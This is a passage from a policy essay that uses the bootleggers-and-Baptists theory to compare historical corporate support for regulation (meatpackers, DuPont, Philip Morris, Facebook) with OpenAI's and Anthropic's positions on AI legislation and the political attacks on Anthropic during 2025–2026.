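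In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained why such rules get political support. As a government economist, he had expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly regulations, but some feared he would succeed. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars on Sundays because they can then sell illegal liquor without competition. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, and politicians can please both groups while talking only about morality.

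The law may be good even though bootleggers profit from it, but their profit suggests which clauses to check. For example, Baptists would also want the police to arrest bootleggers, and bootleggers would lobby against that. Anthropic is harder to classify than either group because it both makes the moral argument and sells the product.

### The meatpackers and the inspection law of 1906

The large Chicago meatpackers, which critics called the Beef Trust, at first resisted federal regulation. In 1884 they and their allies lobbied against a new federal bureau to control animal diseases. But Germany and other European countries had banned American pork on health grounds, and American meat exports had fallen by almost half between 1881 and 1882. A government certificate might reopen those markets, so the packers welcomed an 1891 law that provided inspection at taxpayers' expense. *Playing the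 Defense* (Newman, 2024) gives a detailed account, though Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, is unsympathetic to regulation.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared in February 1906, and its descriptions of filthy packinghouses caused meat sales to drop. Senator Albert Beveridge then proposed strict inspection of all meat sold abroad or across state lines. His bill would also have let the Agriculture Department set sanitary rules and made the packers pay for the inspectors. Their representative told a House committee that the packers had "no objection" to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted Congress to cover smaller companies, which were not inspected and so lost nothing to condemned animals.

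Politicians at the time disagreed about what the packers wanted. *The Commoner*'s "Mr. Roosevelt and the Meat Inspection Bill" (1906) printed Roosevelt's correspondence with James Wadsworth, who chaired the committee and had drafted a substitute for Beveridge's bill. Roosevelt called the substitute "very, very bad" and said it would suit packers who objected to thorough inspection. He particularly disliked a clause that let packers challenge inspectors' decisions in federal court. Wadsworth answered that the packers had insisted on rigid inspection because "their life depends upon it". Both men may have been right, since the packers needed customers to trust the inspectors but also wanted a way to get inspectors' decisions overruled.

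Congress dropped the court clause but made taxpayers pay for inspection. The final law required federal inspectors to examine meat sold across state lines or abroad, and required packers to meet the Agriculture Department's sanitary standards.

Kolko thought the meat industry supported the law that regulated it. Newman finds this too simple, because the packers did not start the campaign and accepted the law only after they had changed it. Klein, writing for History.com, quotes the author Deborah Blum, who says the packers gave in when contracts began to disappear. These accounts differ mainly on who took the initiative, but in all of them the packers came to accept federal inspection.

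Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's annual profits rose from 6% to more than 9% of its net worth. Smaller companies had to rebuild their plants, whereas the large ones had already modernized. He concludes that the law helped the large packers at the public's expense. The claim that it helped the large packers is better supported than the claim that it hurt the public. A law that closed dirty plants would also have reduced the number of packers, and Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat. His figure for the effect on prices, about 25%, is the industry's estimate.

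Law and Libecap studied the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day. Business groups had pushed for the law to gain an advantage over competitors, but they did not benefit as they expected because they could not fully control the agency that enforced it or the legal environment.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company came to support limits on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but it lobbied for delay and warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* cites a 1975 trade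 magazine in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish".

In 1980 DuPont helped set up a group to lobby against further regulation of CFCs. The company then stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

British scientists' discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 changed the politics of CFC regulation. The next year DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. An environmental group had also sued the American government, and according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required officials to decide whether to restrict domestic production. DuPont feared strict rules that applied only in the United States. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of an earlier American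 ban on CFCs in spray cans. In September 1986 the company came out in favor of international limits.

DuPont also expected to make money. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and were difficult for smaller companies to make. Only governments could create a market for them. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore think that economic interest, together with the ozone hole and the threat of American rules, shaped the treaty. Other scholars give more credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who persuaded governments, and eventually DuPont, that the danger was real. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since DuPont had known about the substitutes for years before it supported a treaty.

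The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by about 2000. DuPont had wanted a slower transition than American regulators did, but governments later tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out. The ozone layer is now recovering, and scientists expect most of it to return to its 1980 condition by around the middle of this century. The treaty still needs enforcement. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes evidence of illegal CFC production in China.

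This is the clearest case of a company's profit coinciding with the public interest. People paid more for the chemicals in a refrigerator, but those were a small part of its price, and the switch prevented enormous harm.

The interests later diverged. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which inherited DuPont's refrigerant business, met the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017 to promote its newest coolants. It also wanted the agency's help in holding off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

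### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, spent decades fighting regulation. According to *Hiding in the Shadows*, it worked through trade associations and other businesses to make opposition to a Massachusetts ingredient-disclosure rule look local and widespread. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, the tobacco companies sued and eventually won in the Supreme Court.

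The company changed its position as its legal and public standing collapsed. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes its heavy losses in court and the 1998 settlement in which the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The company was already privately preparing for regulation. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* quotes a 1999 internal presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unresolved scientific questions. The industry was still fighting the FDA in court at the time.

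Philip Morris endorsed FDA regulation and negotiated the details with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a close match for Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The company sold about half of America's cigarettes, and limits on advertising would make it harder for competitors to win over Marlboro smokers. Competitors called the FDA bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The public-health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that the company also hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible. This resembles the critics' worry about Anthropic, though Philip Morris sought legitimacy from a law rather than from voluntary restraint.

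An early version of the bill failed in 2004, and Congress passed the law in 2009. It gave the FDA power to set product standards and review new products, banned most flavored cigarettes but not menthol, and required large picture warnings on packs. It barred the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether or reducing their nicotine to zero.

*Compromise or Capitulation?*, an analysis in a medical journal, objected that the law also overrode state and local rules on matters such as product standards and labeling. States had earlier used such rules to require cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked federal action. The analysis also warned that the FDA would have to consider technical feasibility and the risk of creating a black market before issuing rules, which would give companies many grounds to sue.

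The record partly supports that warning. An appeals court struck down the first picture warnings in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, and *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that lawsuits had postponed them again in December 2022, more than thirteen years after the law passed. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew it in January 2025. Smoking has fallen a great deal since 2009, but it was already falling, and taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes make it hard to say how much the law contributed.

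### Facebook and the internet

Facebook, now Meta, had a weaker record of supporting specific laws. In 2018 it gave $200,000 to a campaign against a proposed California privacy law. It stopped funding the campaign after the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That April, Mark Zuckerberg endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising that Congress never passed.

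In a March 2019 *Washington Post* op-ed, Zuckerberg called for regulation of harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of personal data between services. He suggested that other countries adopt rules like the European Union's privacy law, which already bound Facebook in Europe. Common rules would have simplified Facebook's business and let it share the blame for unpopular decisions about what people could post. Facebook's size would also have made compliance easier for it than for smaller firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European privacy law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

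The United States has still not passed a general privacy law, but the European Union went further than Facebook had asked. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and pay for annual independent audits, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. A second law limits how dominant platforms use their market power, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking it. By then Zuckerberg had accused Europe of institutionalizing censorship and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that targeted American companies. Facebook's support for regulation did not last once it faced rules it had not chosen. It is too early to say how much either law has improved the internet.

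### Altman's request for a license

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for more specific regulation than Zuckerberg had, but later withdrew the request. In May 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. There was no bill for OpenAI to support, so the proposal did not commit the company to anything.

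In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should deal with the risks the bill addressed. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he again urged lawmakers to reject such a requirement and to pay for testing at the Commerce Department instead.

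OpenAI then moved partway back. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) reported in July that Altman supported federal legislation. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reported that in September the company asked for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessments, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a gate could be close to a license if a public body could block deployment, but it would be much weaker if a company only had to complete a test.

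That month OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Unlike the licensing proposal, this was an actual bill. It would also override state rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that a political committee OpenAI's president was helping to fund shared that aim.

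Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman* that Altman also promised OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. By the end of September, the company had asked for binding rules, offered voluntary restraint and signed the White House accord.

Altman may have sincerely changed his mind about licensing, since the technology and the competition with China changed after 2023. But a legislator who put off writing a bill because OpenAI seemed willing to accept a license would have found, two years later, that the company opposed licensing.

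### How Anthropic compares

These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they show what can happen when a leading company supports regulation, but not how often. The table compares them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Specific measure it backed | Whether the rule constrained it | Who wrote and enforced the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large meatpackers | The inspection law of 1906, after changes they wanted | Yes, inspectors could condemn their meat, but taxpayers paid | Congress, using a draft by the packers' allies; the Agriculture Department enforced it |
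| DuPont | The Montreal Protocol | Yes, it ended a major product but created a market for substitutes | Governments negotiated it and national regulators enforced it |
| Philip Morris | The tobacco law of 2009 | Partly, but the FDA could not ban cigarettes | Congress, after the company helped to negotiate the bill; the FDA enforces it |
| Facebook | The Honest Ads Act, which failed | European laws did, in ways it had not requested | European institutions |
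| OpenAI | None for licensing in 2023; the FRONTIER Act in 2026 | Not yet, because neither became law | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic | SB 53 and the Illinois audit law | Slightly in California; more in Illinois once audits begin | State legislatures wrote them, after changes Anthropic had requested in Illinois; state officials enforce them |

Anthropic has a better record than Facebook or OpenAI of supporting specific bills that became law. It also asked for mandatory testing in 2023, when it faced no scandal of its own. The meatpackers, DuPont, Philip Morris and the chemical companies behind Responsible Care changed their positions only under heavy pressure. Some kind of law was already likely by the time those companies supported regulation, so their support probably affected what the law said more than whether it passed. Anthropic's early request is better evidence of sincerity, but it had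 less effect because Congress was under less pressure to act.

Anthropic's record is less impressive when judged by whether the rules constrain it. SB 53 mostly requires what the company was already doing, so in one respect it fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But the law exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, so it is poorly suited to holding back start-ups. The competitors most likely to face new costs are large companies that have taken fewer precautions, and the public has good reason to want them to spend more.

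Amodei's proposed speed limits would constrain Anthropic far more, since they would delay its own use of new models. Even these limits could benefit Anthropic commercially, because a leading company loses less from slowing down if its competitors must slow down too. As with DuPont, that benefit would not be a reason to reject the limits if they prevented a disaster.

The comparison is least flattering to Anthropic on who writes the rules. Roosevelt objected to the packers' preferred bill because it let judges overrule the inspectors, and Anthropic's draft federal bill had a similar provision. Like the tobacco law, it would have overridden state rules.

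DuPont's example suggests that a weak first law can do a lot of good if governments can strengthen it later. The Montreal Protocol began with a partial cut and became a ban as the evidence improved, whereas companies have used lawsuits to delay important rules under the tobacco law for years. New York's new AI office will have power to write further rules, which gives the state's law some of the treaty's flexibility. Anthropic's draft lacked that flexibility, so AI companies could have blocked stronger federal rules by keeping Congress divided.

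## Attacks on Anthropic for favouring regulation

Many opponents of AI regulation have attacked Anthropic, though they would have reason to welcome the company if it had made self-governance look respectable. The attacks count against the claim that it has done so, but how much depends on what each attack was about. Anthropic and the Trump administration have quarreled over state laws, weapons, surveillance, political bias and access to models, and only the quarrels about regulation bear directly on whether the company's example has weakened the case for law.

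### David Sacks and the charge of capture

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered on X on October 14, fifteen days after Newsom signed SB 53. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

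Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's work for the government and said Anthropic had opposed only one proposal in Trump's budget bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with lower revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

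The exemption is a good answer in the case of SB 53. The point about customers is weaker. A start-up that builds a product on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own large model is a competitor, and Anthropic could profit from having many customers and few competitors.

Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role in the state laws. SB 53 grew out of the report by Newsom's experts, and Clark had criticized New York's RAISE Act. If Anthropic had been mainly responsible for the state laws, its defenders would find premise 4 much easier to address.

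The argument resumed in August 2026, by which time Sacks had left his post as czar and Anthropic was asking for mandatory testing and a government power to block models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. After the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tried to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. In response, Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He predicted that long queues for testing would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints.

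The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against mandatory testing than against SB 53. A six-month wait for testing would annoy Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $65 billion a year, but might put a company with one model and little cash out of business. Anthropic's June framework addresses much of this problem by covering only developers that earn or spend very large sums. It would still cover a well-funded newcomer, and a start-up that relies on a large developer's open-weight models could suffer if testing rules discouraged the developer from releasing them. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for such models.

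Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison is a little generous, since very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But the main obstacle is the cost of computing power, which would keep most competitors out even if Congress never passed a law.

### Leading the Future

The industry's main political committee against strict AI rules is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. Bloomberg's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the group hoped to repeat the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections.

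Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the pro-AI super PAC had intervened in nearly 30 races by June. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it had $31.5 million left at the end of that month, after giving $10 million to each of two affiliated committees.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while groups that favored AI safety, including the Anthropic-funded Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect.

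This spending is better evidence than Sacks's posts, which cost nothing. Investors would not put more than $100 million into fighting laws they thought the industry's good behavior had already made unlikely, so they evidently saw binding rules as a real threat in 2026. But the spending doesn't show how large the threat would have been without Anthropic. If the company's example had cut the chance of a strict law from 60% to 40%, opponents of the law would still have had good reason to fight it.

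### The Pentagon's blacklist

The fiercest attacks on Anthropic came in a dispute over military contracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

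In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated how AI would change surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

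Amodei publicly refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, but neither he nor Trump mentioned AI regulation.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing its position. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

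On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

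The courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but the speech in Lin's case was about how the military should use AI, not regulation. Amodei, however, told staff in a leaked memo that Anthropic's support for AI regulation was one reason the Pentagon disfavored it, along with its failure to support Trump and its refusal to give up the two limits.

The timing does not support him on regulation. Anthropic campaigned for AI laws for years, and during that time the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Relations broke down when Anthropic refused the new terms. Sacks's attacks may have made officials less patient with the company, but Lin's account of the negotiations does not show this.

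The identity of Anthropic's supporters in court also suggests that the Pentagon dispute was separate from the one over regulation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the Cato Institute, which had welcomed the White House accord as a path to self-regulation, and from Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two industry groups that had opposed SB 1047. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, criticized officials for making flimsy allegations against a business. People who want little regulation of AI could consistently oppose Anthropic on SB 53 and support it against Hegseth.

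The dispute bears indirectly on self-governance, because Anthropic's two limits were voluntary restrictions that went further than the law. Hegseth objected that the president and the public should decide such matters, "not unelected tech executives". Many critics of self-governance would accept that principle, but they would want Congress to write the limits, whereas Hegseth was content to do without them. Seven months later Trump was praising the industry's "self-policing", so the administration welcomed private rules that might replace regulation of companies after rejecting ones that restrained the government.

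### Fable, Mythos and the "hoax"

The June 2026 dispute, in which officials forced Fable and Mythos offline, was about whether a particular model was safe to make available. Kahn describes the officials' action as a temporary restriction on foreign access. The action still worried the British government, which began to assess how losing access to American models would harm its economy and security.

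This episode counts against premise 1 more directly than the Pentagon dispute does, because officials could have trusted Anthropic's safeguards and instead overrode them within hours. But the episode may also have made a law seem less necessary. A president whose officials can force a model offline in an afternoon may see no need for a statute that would limit how they do it. Trump came close to saying this in September, when he told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation automatically.

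Trump had another reason to see no need for a law. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Someone who believes this did not need Anthropic's safety policy to reassure him, so the critics' argument cannot explain Trump's own opposition to regulation. The argument better fits a legislator who takes the danger seriously and is looking for a reason to wait.

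### What the hostility shows

Sacks's posts and Leading the Future's spending show that prominent opponents of regulation do not regard Anthropic as an ally. But these opponents can fight Anthropic's lobbying and still use its good conduct to argue against regulation. Their hostility therefore doesn't show that the company does more to bring rules about than to prevent them, or that the critics have misjudged it.

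In August, Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. About six weeks later, on September 29, after Amodei and five other executives had signed the accord, Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The two statements are compatible because his accusation of fear-mongering targets Anthropic's warnings, not its safeguards. His position is roughly that the danger is smaller than Amodei claims and that the industry can deal with it, and Anthropic's safeguards support the second claim.

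Someone who wants no new laws would prefer that Anthropic keep its safety policy, outside testers and classifiers, but stop asking Congress for anything. Attacking the company whenever it lobbies is a sensible way to push it in that direction. The attacks are therefore good evidence that its lobbying worries opponents of regulation, but poor evidence about how much its conduct reassures everyone else. Critics would have more to explain if the administration had refused to let Anthropic sign the accord, or had told the public not to trust its safeguards.

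### Partisanship

The attacks could harm the case for binding rules by making AI safety one party's cause. A Republican senator who hears the president call Anthropic a radical left company may see any bill it supports as left-wing. A safety bill in 2027 will probably need some Republican support to reach a vote in the Senate.

Amodei seems to have seen the danger early. In his October 2025 statement, he praised Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI, cited the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley on chip exports, and used a study from a conservative think tank to answer the separate charge that Claude was politically biased. He had less control over who came to his defense. One of the first was Reid Hoffman, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and is a major donor to Democrats, so his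 support was unlikely to impress Republicans.

So far the damage looks limited. Nearly a year after Sacks's first attack, Hawley was calling for mandatory testing and Senator John Kennedy was trying to pass an AI "emergency button" bill. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that seventeen former officials from both parties backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing in October. Their support is weaker evidence, because they warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", and someone who dislikes AI regulation could back Anthropic for that reason.

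### Credibility with everyone else

People who distrust Sacks or Trump may trust Anthropic more because of the attacks. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic kept its two limits even though it told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few of its other public positions have cost it as much.

That added trust could help Anthropic when it asks for a law, but it could also strengthen the effect critics worry about. Democrats are the legislators most likely to admire a company for defying Hegseth and most likely to write a strict AI bill. In Kolcava's Swiss experiment, companies' voluntary efforts reduced support for government action mainly among the people who had favoured it most. A Democrat might reason that a company willing to lose the Pentagon's business over its principles can be trusted to keep its other promises.

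Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, the same day that Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. It removed the promise to pause, which was Anthropic's most demanding limit on itself. That same week, Anthropic held to two limits on how the government could use its models.

The attacks have not made everyone trust Anthropic. After winning in Manhattan, Lasher told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He seems to have seen a fight between two rich companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than between a responsible company and its enemies. He had just beaten a candidate whom Anthropic's allies supported, so his reaction isn't typical, but it suggests that voters and politicians may not distinguish between AI companies that spend money on elections.

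### How the two charges fit together

Sacks says Anthropic brings about too much regulation, while other critics say it leaves the country with too little. Often they are only applying different standards. SB 53 requires more than Sacks wants and much less than SB 1047 would have, so objections from both sides don't necessarily mean the law has two separate faults.

Both charges could also be true in a more serious way, because a law can be expensive to comply with and still do little for safety. Suppose Congress makes every developer spend $5 million a year on an evaluator, and lets evaluators approve almost anything. Anthropic would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay a quarter of it. The law would shield Anthropic from competition without making the public safer from dangerous models. If legislators had settled for the law because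 Anthropic's own practice made it look adequate, Sacks and the critics would both be right.

The table shows how the charges depend on who bears the cost and how much protection the public gets.

| | Law gives strong protection | Law gives weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls mainly on smaller competitors | Sacks has a point, though the law may still be worth having | Both charges could be true |
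| Cost falls on the largest developers, including Anthropic | Neither charge holds | The critics could be right |

SB 53 belongs in the bottom right, since it exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties and sets no minimum standard for safeguards. Amodei's proposed speed limits would belong in the bottom left if Congress made them binding on Anthropic and enforceable by regulators. Exempting small companies can therefore answer Sacks's objection, but it doesn't address the critics' question of what the law requires of large ones.

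The charges conflict more over what Anthropic has caused. Sacks thinks there would be fewer AI laws without it, whereas the critics think there would be stronger ones. Both claims can still be true if Anthropic's support brings weaker laws sooner and these take the place of stricter ones. New York came closest to this when it cut back the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, although Anthropic was not the only influence on either law.

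The capture charge can also prevent binding rules by itself. A senator who believes Sacks may vote against a testing bill because Anthropic supports it, and the public ends up with no law, the same result as if the senator had trusted the company to regulate itself. The remedies differ, however. Anthropic should say more loudly that its good conduct is not enough if that conduct has reassured a senator. But louder support will make matters worse if Sacks has persuaded the senator that the bill is a scheme to help Anthropic, and the company might do more good by leaving the argument to Hawley.
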